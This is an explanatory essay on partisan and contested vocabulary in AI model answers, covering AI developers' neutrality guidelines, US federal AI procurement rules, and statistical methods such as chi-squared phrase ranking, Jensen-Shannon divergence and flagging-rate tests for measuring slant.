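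The original's last sentence, about an "intersectional lens" and a "double burden", had no figures on girls to support it. Rewording it in plain English would have left it unsupported, so the new version states what is missing. A model that can search should look up the suspension rates of Black and white girls and boys and report all four.

An editor can check the standard by repairing the right-coded answer in the same way. The editor would move "family breakdown" to the end, with a definition and an attribution, and cut "victimhood culture" because nothing in the answer supports it. The figure on fights would stay, with the 46 percent beside it, but the editor would cut the "colorblind lens" along with the intersectional one. The two repaired answers should be nearly the same, and if a reader can still tell which one was originally left-coded, the editor was stricter with one side.

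The repair lengthened the answer from 76 words to 146, which is too long for a user who wanted one sentence. A fair short version would give the two percentages and add that researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from behavior, from sorting between schools and from unequal treatment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's list has six items. Five ask Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", and engage respectfully without unsolicited judgement or persuasion. The other asks it to use neutral rather than politically loaded terminology "where possible". Anthropic doesn't list the loaded terms or explain when using a neutral one counts as possible. The exception most obviously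 covers cases like Crenshaw's, where no neutral substitute exists, but the wording could also permit whichever word a model produces most easily.

The list applies only on Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that use Claude through its API may configure it to reflect their own values. Claude could therefore write "systemic racism" for a progressive charity's chatbot and "family breakdown" for a conservative magazine's without breaching the list.

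Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude and is used directly in training. In its passage on politics, quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as "most professionals interacting with the public do". The comparison fits vocabulary well, because a doctor or librarian who serves a whole town learns to avoid words that half the town would take as a political signal.

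Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the constitution, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that training on a narrow rule can change a model's behavior broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A ban on the word "intersectionality" would be a rule of this kind. Anyone could check compliance with a text search, but the model would be unable to explain Crenshaw's work.

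OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under the heading "Seek the truth together", models should by default assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Users can change both defaults, and users and developers can change most of the Spec's guidelines. Objectivity alone doesn't settle which words to use, since a sociologist may sincerely regard "systemic racism" as an objective description. OpenAI's separate evaluation of political bias partly addresses this by counting one-sided framing as bias.

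### The American government's standard

Section 1 of the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025, calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Under the order, DEI includes incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The list does not include "privilege". The section also gives three examples of model failures: one model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. None of these examples concerns the words a model uses in an analysis.

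Section 3 contains the requirements for federal purchases and mentions neither intersectionality nor systemic racism. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual and analytical questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its second, "ideological neutrality", requires that they not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

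Under this wording, a federal employee can ask for an explanation of intersectionality and get one. The wording is less clear about whether a model may use the phrase "systemic racism" unprompted. If the model picked up the phrase from ordinary training text, no developer encoded it intentionally, but an official might still argue that the response favors a dogma. The order also tells the budget office to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a vendor could argue that disclosing a slant is enough to comply.

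The list in section 1 would make a poor test set for slant, because every concept on it is associated with the left. The order's own wording is also loaded, as one would expect of a political document, so an analysis should not adopt "woke" or "transgenderism" from it as neutral labels. The order applies only to what the federal government buys, and it includes a statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work in the marketplace.

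The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI", so the neutrality requirement no longer singles out one side. The memo mentions neither intersectionality nor systemic racism. It relies mostly on disclosure. Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased outputs. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

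Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. The complaint about existing contracts has a clear basis in the text, since agencies are to amend them "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The complaint about self-evaluation is harder for the government to answer, because a vendor could submit an impressive score after testing its model only for left-coded terms, or only for right-coded ones.

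Agencies have since put the memo into practice in different ways. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies both principles to all new solicitations and orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, revised its proposed clause twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

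Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft of the GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. But the government may still run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

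One day later, on October 20, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy said that compliance with the order and the budget office's memo was mandatory, and supplied contract templates. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) described the templates as adaptable to the risk of each purchase. So in late 2026 the order and the memo are both in force, but the contract wording depends on the agency. "Unsolicited ideological content" could apply equally well to an unprompted use of "systemic racism" or "family breakdown".

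### Should a model avoid one side's vocabulary?

People who think chatbots should be neutral begin with the audience. A sociologist who writes "systemic racism" in a journal is addressing colleagues who know the theory and can publish a reply. A chatbot uses the same term with a graduate student and a retired police officer, neither of whom asked for a theory. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) collects the general arguments for neutrality: it leaves people free to decide for themselves, shows equal respect for their views, and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. Another is that the public already expects neutrality from other institutions that serve everyone, such as universities and government.

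Quarles and Bozarth's experiment suggests that the phrase "white privilege" can reduce white people's support for a cause, so someone who wants the police officer to consider evidence of unequal treatment also has a practical reason to leave the phrase out.

Defenders of the terms reply that scholars adopted them because they needed them. "Systemic racism" names the idea that an institution can harm a racial group without anyone's present ill will, as GM's seniority rule did, and "racial disparities" doesn't express that idea. On this view, political controversy has no bearing on whether a term is accurate. If controversy counted against a term, any party could take a word out of use by attacking it. The executive order looks to them like an attempt to do that. It lists two academic concepts as part of a destructive ideology, and in their view a company that removes them from its model has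 let a government decide what scholars may say. Brookings contrasts the order with Joe Biden's, which warned that AI systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Anyone who shares that concern will worry that a model without words for discrimination will be worse at describing it.

Some critics suspect that companies have already given in. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats Anthropic's training as a way to bring Claude into line with current US political demands, and cites a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The trait is weak evidence for this because it continues "alongside more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic has trained models on traits of this sort since early 2024, more than a year before the order. The political climate might still explain why the company publicized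 the traits in November 2025.

The defenders have a strong case against deleting the terms and a weaker one for using them without flagging. Careful scholars do flag them, and a model could follow the systematic review of school discipline that declared its assumption at the outset. The worry about parties attacking words is also less serious if a term counts as contested only when informed people dispute what it assumes. Scholars, for example, were already arguing over what intersectionality claims when a president named it. Deciding who counts as informed is hard, since sociologists, economists and school principals all know something about suspensions and may disagree about whose vocabulary is standard.

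"Established" is an ambiguous criterion. On immigration, "undocumented" is common in academic writing and "alien" is the term in federal law, so both sides can appeal to established usage. If the aim is a phrase most readers can accept, "immigrants without legal status" is a better choice.

### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space is a mistake if the evidence for them isn't equally strong. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and say it makes less credible views appear equally valid. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model may have to include worse information to balance them.

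In their own test of four models, for example, they turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions of opinion and judged that a good model should simply answer them. GPT-4o did so 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave a survey of viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. These models are now old, GPT-4o itself labeled the answers, and human checkers agreed with only 75 percent of a sample of its labels. The judgment that a model should simply answer is also open to doubt, because the Declaration covers matters such as social security and paid holidays, and Americans still disagree politically about whether the state should guarantee them. The researchers themselves describe their desired answers as subjective.

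A model can best avoid false balance by deciding separately for each claim whether balance is needed. Under Anthropic's list, it should give several perspectives only where consensus is missing, and under the executive order, it should acknowledge uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The suspension answer can state the 8 and 22 percent figures without a counterweight, but it should cover several causes because more than one has evidence behind it. The weight given to competing evidence can also differ. Presenting the study behind the 2018 policy change and Huang's reanalysis as two equal opinions would mislead readers, since Huang identified a specific flaw in the earlier study.

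People who warn about false balance can make the opposite mistake and treat a disputed explanation as settled. The evidence that a racial gap in suspensions exists is overwhelming, but it doesn't by itself establish the cause. A count of suspended students isn't enough to support the claim "The evidence is clear that systemic racism drives suspensions," nor is a count of fights enough for "The evidence is clear that schools punish behavior, not race."

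### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues take a third position, that full neutrality is impossible but worth approximating. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also political. Saying nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Developers also face technical obstacles, since training data come from people with opinions, and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted individual answers.

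The conclusion is more persuasive for whole answers than for single words. An answer has to select facts, and any selection favors somebody. But "22 percent of those suspended" is not a moderate position just because it leaves out the cause, and in many sentences a plain phrase will satisfy nearly everyone. Fisher and colleagues would probably accept this, because they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

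They propose eight ways to come closer to it. The table applies them to the question about suspensions.

| Technique | What the user would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | No help |
| Avoidance | Related facts, without the cause | Frustrating, and bare facts can seem to endorse the status quo |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable explanation | Long, and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
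| Output transparency | One side's explanation, labeled as such | The slant remains |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | Ignores individual needs, and all the answers may share a slant |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | Reinforces existing beliefs |
| System transparency | An answer from a model whose leanings the developer has published | The leanings remain |
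| Neutrality through diversity | A choice among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and few models that lean right |

Some of these approximations of neutrality conflict. Uniform neutrality requires a model to give about the same answer whatever it is told about the user, such as whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ, so a developer has to choose between the two. The framework leaves developers a lot of freedom, and a company could label almost any behavior as one of the approximations. It is more useful for stating which kind of neutrality a developer is aiming for than for deciding whether a model is fair.

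The rewritten suspension answer mostly follows reasonable pluralism and uses plain words where they suffice. All three camps could accept it, though a defender of established terms might complain that "systemic racism" appears too late. They would also agree that a model should provide an intersectional analysis of school discipline when a student asks for one, because the user chose the framework. Even the executive order makes an exception for judgements that the user prompts.

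They differ on a model that uses "systemic racism" by default and carries a public notice that it leans left. People who want a shared vocabulary would reject the model, because the retired police officer never reads the notice. A defender of established terms might see no need for the notice. Fisher and colleagues would count it as system transparency, but they also cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. The model's vendor could argue that the disclosure satisfies the executive order.

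## Counting partisan and contested words

The most direct way to check a model's vocabulary is to count the words it writes. Researchers who have done this mostly counted partisan phrases, which one party uses more than the other. Not all partisan phrases are contested. Democrats in Congress say "minimum wage" more often than Republicans do, but Republicans can use the phrase without accepting a claim they reject. "Death tax" is both partisan and contested. A model could therefore use the two parties' phrases equally often and still write "because of white privilege" as if nobody disputed the idea.

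### Finding the phrases that separate the parties

In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used differences of this kind to score 433 American daily newspapers for slant. In 2005, the Washington Post printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times printed it only 1.3 times as often.

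To choose their phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to count the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, after removing very common words such as "the" and merging related forms such as "tax cut" and "tax cuts". They then dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and phrases that turn up everywhere, such as "third quarter". They ranked the rest by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if both parties used a phrase at the same rate, and kept the top 500 of each length.

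For a single phrase, let a be the number of times Republicans use it and b the number of times Democrats do. Let c and d be the number of times Republicans and Democrats use all other phrases, and let N be the total of all four counts. Then:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

If the parties use the phrase at the same rate, ad equals bc and the statistic is zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro print the formula without N. Leaving out N divides every phrase's value by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change, but the usual thresholds for statistical significance apply only when N is included.

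Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats use a phrase 900 times and Republicans use it 300 times, and that each party says a million phrases in total. Then ad − bc is 300 × 999,100 − 900 × 999,700, or −600 million. Squaring that and dividing by the denominator gives 0.00015, and multiplying by N, which is two million, gives about 300. If the parties used the phrase equally, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so this phrase clearly leans Democratic. The statistic doesn't show which way a phrase leans, so the analyst has to check which party used it more.

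Chi-squared gives a low score to a phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat ever said, because a single use is weak evidence. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would be infinite for that phrase and would put it at the top of the list.

Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how the use of each phrase varied with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of its 2004 vote. From a newspaper's use of the 1,000 phrases, they then estimated how Republican its district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. These scores are noisy. When they scored members of Congress the same way, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the politics of the members' constituencies, which means that about 37 percent of the variation reflected those politics. They suggested treating the remaining 63 percent as a benchmark for the noise in the newspapers'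 scores. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of the newspapers. The scores also place newspapers only relative to each other, because Gentzkow and Shapiro had no example of unbiased reporting for comparison.

### Applying the method to language models

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, applied the idea to language models. Rozado used the same chi-squared formula, also without N, to select 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats favored and 1,000 that Republicans favored from congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence", "voting rights" and "affordable care", and the Republican ones included "illegal immigrants", "religious freedom" and "job creators".

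In place of Gentzkow and Shapiro's regressions, Rozado used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. Let p and q be the two sets, each adding up to 1, and let m be their average, so that mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 for each phrase i. The standard formula is:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 bits if the two sets are identical and 1 bit if they have no phrase in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans. A negative score means the model uses the phrases in proportions closer to the Democrats'.

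In an example with only three phrases, the phrases account for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the Democrats' uses, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the Republicans', and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of the model's. The average of the model and the Democrats is 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. Measured against that average, the sum is 0.0116 for the Democrats and 0.0109 for the model, so the divergence is about 0.011 bits. The same steps for the model and the Republicans give about 0.043 bits. The score is 0.011 − 0.043, or about −0.03, which means the model is nearer the Democrats.

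Rozado tested 20 conversational models, 6 base models and 2 models deliberately trained to lean left or right, called LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, in response to prompts such as "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning [topic]." Each model also wrote 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists.

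All 20 conversational models used the phrases in proportions closer to the Democrats'. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT scored strongly Democratic and RightwingGPT only slightly Republican. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' politics.

The correlation of 0.80 is a good result for ranking outlets, but it does not show that a score of zero is neutral. If every score moved towards the Democrats by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The result for RightwingGPT is a reason to suspect such a shift, because a model trained to lean right should score well to the right of zero. Rozado thought that LeftwingGPT might be the more extreme of the two models. Another explanation, which Rozado called speculative, was that Democratic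 phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" might be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, prose with no slant would also score as Democratic.

The word score can also reflect a text's subject rather than the model's slant. For each model, the score covered 810 texts about policy and 4,350 (84 percent) about public figures. A short profile of a senator who campaigned for gun control will probably contain "gun violence" whoever writes it. The policy prompts could affect the score too. One topic was voting rights, and "voting rights" is a Democratic phrase, so repeating the prompt's wording would have moved a model's score towards the Democrats.

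The gap between base and conversational models is also hard to interpret because base models often write incoherently. Rozado warned that the resulting noise could make their lean look milder than it is. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, instead of generated text. It derives a partisan scale from the activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It then uses that scale to score the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as they read the same 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The scale came from the assistant version, however, so it may fit the base version less well. The scores also don't show which words either version would write.

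The conversational models Rozado tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on the models of 2026. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, rebuilt the phrase list from the 2021 Congressional Record, but they used it to score Reddit comments, some of them probably written with ChatGPT's help, rather than a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts.

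### What a phrase list misses or miscounts

A list of two-word phrases cannot include the single words "intersectionality" or "privilege." It could include "white privilege" and "systemic racism," but only if members of Congress say them often and one party says them much more than the other. Members of Congress use little academic vocabulary, so the list probably misses many academic terms.

Phrases reflect what people talk about as well as how they talk about it. Gentzkow and Shapiro's most Democratic phrases for 2005 include "Rosa Parks" and "Arctic refuge", and their most Republican ones include "Grand Ole Opry" and "Tongass national forest". None of these names is itself slanted. They excluded one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its matches came from "African American", which strongly predicts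 liberal politics in Congress. The Defender is a Black newspaper, so it would have used the phrase often whatever its politics.

Comparing rival names for the same thing largely removes the effect of how often a subject comes up. If a model writes "estate tax" 90 times and "death tax" 10 times, the useful measure is the 90 percent share for "estate tax" rather than either count. This only works when a rival name exists, and "intersectionality" has no exact equivalent.

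Criticism of a term adds to its count as much as sincere use does. Suppose Republicans attacked "critical race theory" in Congress more often than Democrats defended it. The chi-squared method would then classify the phrase as Republican, and a model that explained the theory sympathetically would get a more right-leaning score for using it. If the two parties mentioned the phrase equally often, it would not be on the list of partisan phrases.

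Even when both parties use a word sincerely, they may mean different things by it. In *Frankly Speaking*, Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026) studied 10,420 email newsletters that members of Congress sent between 2010 and 2025. Democrats and Republicans wrote about election integrity at comparable rates, so a count would show no difference. The researchers therefore trained separate models for each party and year to find which words each party used in similar contexts. By 2024, Democrats used "integrity", "voter" and "election" alongside the language of access and administration, while Republicans used them alongside phrases such as "citizenship verification" and "noncitizen voting".

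Their method is noisy, because two such models trained on different texts place even an identically used word some distance apart. Robinette and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each election term with 100 other words of similar frequency. Most of the election terms diverged no more than those words did, and the clearest evidence came from the lists of neighboring words. The newsletters also show how a word list can become out of date. Before 2021, "stolen" hardly appeared, and in 2012 it referred to things like stolen passports and identity theft. In 2021 it came to refer to the presidential election.

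Single-word lists can give badly wrong results outside the setting they were made for. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored posts from Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write to each other, using 47 left-leaning and 51 right-leaning terms. "Privilege", "intersectional" and "systemic racism" count as left, while "woke", "freedom" and "based" count as right. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the 2,374 agents that used enough of these terms to be scored averaged +0.59, which would make them strongly right-wing. A grader model that read the posts of all 10,659 agents gave them an average of 0.00.

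The two averages cover different sets of agents, and many posts probably had no political content for the grader to find. But much of the gap probably arises because the counted words also have nonpolitical meanings. "Based" is slang for admirably unconcerned with others' opinions, but it also appears in the phrase "based on". "Freedom" is on the researchers' list of philosophy keywords as well as their right-wing list. The same problem could affect "privilege", because programmers use "least privilege" to mean giving software only the access it needs. An agent that posts about computer security could therefore score as more left-wing on this measure without discussing politics.

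Finally, a text can be slanted without any partisan phrases. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score segments of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Eight features explained 73 percent of the variation in the scores, and the important ones were which party's views a segment supported or criticized and which party it blamed. GPT-4o also labeled the features, which may inflate that figure, but the main associations held after the researchers corrected the labels with human judgements. A language model can likewise blame one party for school suspensions without using a partisan phrase.

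### Large differences and reliable ones

The obvious statistics for ranking single words by partisanship favor either very common words or very rare ones. The political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) found this in *Fightin' Words* when they compared the parties' Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. They subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, and the resulting lists were dominated by "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Neither word is partisan, but both are so frequent that chance alone can produce a sizable difference between the parties.

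Ratios have the opposite fault of giving too much weight to rare words. Republicans' odds of using forms of "baby" in these speeches were 5.4 times Democrats' odds, which makes sense because Republicans framed the issue around the child. But their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high as Democrats'. Researchers often delete common words such as "the" and "her" in advance to keep them from dominating the results, but Monroe and colleagues point out that "her" almost certainly has political content in a debate about abortion.

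They recommend two corrections. The first, which statisticians call a prior, is to add imaginary uses of each word to both parties' counts, in proportion to how common the word is in general. This pulls every estimate towards no difference between the parties, so a word needs strong evidence to count as partisan. The second is to divide the estimate by its standard error.

For one word, let D and R be the two parties' counts and n_D and n_R the total number of words each party speaks. Let α be the number of imaginary uses of this word and α₀ the number for all words together. The difference between the parties, as a log-odds ratio, is:

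δ = ln[(D + α) / (n_D + α₀ − D − α)] − ln[(R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − R − α)]

The variance of δ is approximately 1/(D + α) + 1/(R + α), and dividing δ by the square root of its variance gives a z-score. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is usually taken as a sign that the difference is more than chance.

The table compares this with chi-squared for three invented words. Each party speaks a million words, and the prior adds a million imaginary words to each, divided according to how common each word is in both parties' combined speech.

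| Word | Democratic uses | Republican uses | χ² | δ with prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10,500 | 9,500 | 50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Fairly common | 900 | 300 | 300 | 0.51 | 12.1 |
| Rare | 6 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

The rare word is the most partisan by simple ratio, but its z-score is only 1.3, so seven uses are too few to tell whether the lean is real. The very common word has a high chi-squared and a z-score of 5.0, so its lean towards the Democrats is probably real. But Democrats use it only about 10 percent more than Republicans, a difference few readers would notice. An analyst should report both δ, for the size of the difference, and the z-score, for how reliable it is.

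When Monroe and colleagues used a prior based on all Senate speech, "infant", "alive" and "brutal" replaced "the", "of" and "be" among the top Republican words on abortion. The same calculation could compare a model's answers with encyclopedia articles on the same questions, or an old version of a model with a new one. It works on single words, so it could pick out "privilege" and "intersectionality", but it wouldn't show whether the model had told readers that the words are disputed.

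### Counting contested terms and how often a model flags them

To study how a model uses contested terms, a researcher can start from a list of them and measure the share of answers in which each term appears and the share of those answers that flag it as contested. No published study appears to have measured these shares for "intersectionality" or "privilege" in the answers of current models. Luo and colleagues come closest, since their list includes both "privilege" and "intersectional", but their scores cover the whole list and do not distinguish flagged from unflagged uses.

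The list should contain left-coded and right-coded terms that could plausibly appear in answers to the same questions, such as "systemic racism" and "family breakdown" in answers about school suspensions. The questions must not contain the listed terms or other political cues, because the test measures the model's default vocabulary. A reasonable test might use 100 questions and collect 20 answers to each in separate conversations, since a model's wording varies between attempts.

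A text search can then find every answer that contains a listed term or a variant, such as "intersectional". Human readers remove answers that use the term only in an undisputed sense, such as a lawyer's privilege, or that only mention it. For each remaining answer, they decide whether the model flagged the term. Counting answers is better than counting each use of a term, because a careful writer who defines "systemic racism" once need not define it again two sentences later.

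The readers need written rules for borderline cases before they start. For example, quotation marks alone should not count as flagging a term as contested, and neither should a vague "some critics disagree" at the end of an answer. Readers from both political sides should judge some of the same answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. If they often disagree, the rules need revising.

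Suppose the 2,000 answers produce these results, all invented.

| Term | Answers that use it | Answers that flag it | Flagging rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemic racism | 240 | 60 | 25% | ±5.5 points |
| white privilege | 60 | 12 | 20% | ±10 points |
| intersectionality | 8 | 2 | 25% | Too few for a simple margin |
| family breakdown | 40 | 30 | 75% | ±13 points |

Each margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the flagging rate and n is the number of answers that use the term. For "systemic racism", the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/240) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. The difference between "systemic racism" and "family breakdown" is 50 points with a margin of about 14, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This model treats the right-coded term as disputed and the left-coded one mostly as settled.

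Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula, gives a range of 7 to 59 percent for the flagging rate of "intersectionality", which is too wide to conclude much from. To reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 72 answers that use the word. Since it appears in 8 of every 2,000 answers, they would have to collect about 18,000. They could instead ask more questions about discrimination against Black women, but the closer a question is to Crenshaw's subject, the more appropriate the term is in an answer. If a term never appears in 2,000 answers, one can conclude only that its true rate is probably below 0.15 percent.

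Even the margin for "systemic racism" is too small if the model tends to answer the same question in the same way. Suppose the 240 answers came from 24 questions, with 10 answers each, and flags on any two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would then be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the margin would grow from 5.5 to about 10.5 points. New questions therefore improve the estimate more than further answers to the old ones.

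A flagging rate can also mislead without the number of uses. A model that wrote "systemic racism" in every answer and flagged it half the time would have a better rate than the model in the table, but its readers would see the term unflagged far more often. Counting unflagged uses per 1,000 answers combines the two figures. For the model in the table, "systemic racism" appears unflagged in 180 of the 2,000 answers, or 90 per 1,000, and "family breakdown" in 10, or 5 per 1,000.

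That gap alone would not prove a slant to the left, because the questions may have given the model more occasions to write about racism than about families. To check, researchers can ask equal numbers of questions on subjects where each side's terms tend to come up, and report the results separately. They can also have people from both parties answer the same questions and count their words in the same way. The gap in flagging rates is less sensitive to the choice of questions, since it covers only answers in which the model used the term.

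Developers could improve these figures without making their models fairer. A model that replaced "systemic racism" with "structural racism" would score better if only the first phrase were on the list, although most readers would take the two to mean the same thing. The list needs to include common synonyms, and someone should read a sample of the answers that contain no listed term.

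## Comparing paired answers and using graders

An answer may argue one side's case in three paragraphs and give the other side a few bullet points. A word count cannot detect this, so someone has to read the answers. Because a useful test produces thousands of them, developers now leave most of the reading to a grader model, which scores another model's answers against written criteria. This makes large tests practical, but their results conflict. On one set of questions, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 96 percent for even-handedness in 2025, and the later Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on the same questions, while a newspaper that tested ChatGPT that year found that it most often presented left-leaning arguments.

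### The trouble with multiple choice

Early studies gave models questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis by how strongly they agree with a series of statements. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one statement that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, since nobody chooses it. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models' answers to such tests are unstable. In Phan and colleagues' summary of the finding, rephrasing the statements changes the answers considerably.

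Even a stable answer would be little evidence about vocabulary, because a model that ticks "agree" writes no prose. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) add in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that voters seldom ask a chatbot for its position and mostly ask it to write something. A model can look neutral on a left-right scale and still write tough-on-crime prose about gangs.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

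Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair consists of requests for the same kind of text from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analytical questions, such as what research supports a position.

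Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three criteria. The main one is even-handedness, which is whether both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The other two are whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the model refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (66). Anthropic ran the Claude models with its website's system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still scored highest, but GPT-5 might have done better with its own system prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers. That isn't clearly better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the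 other side's case.

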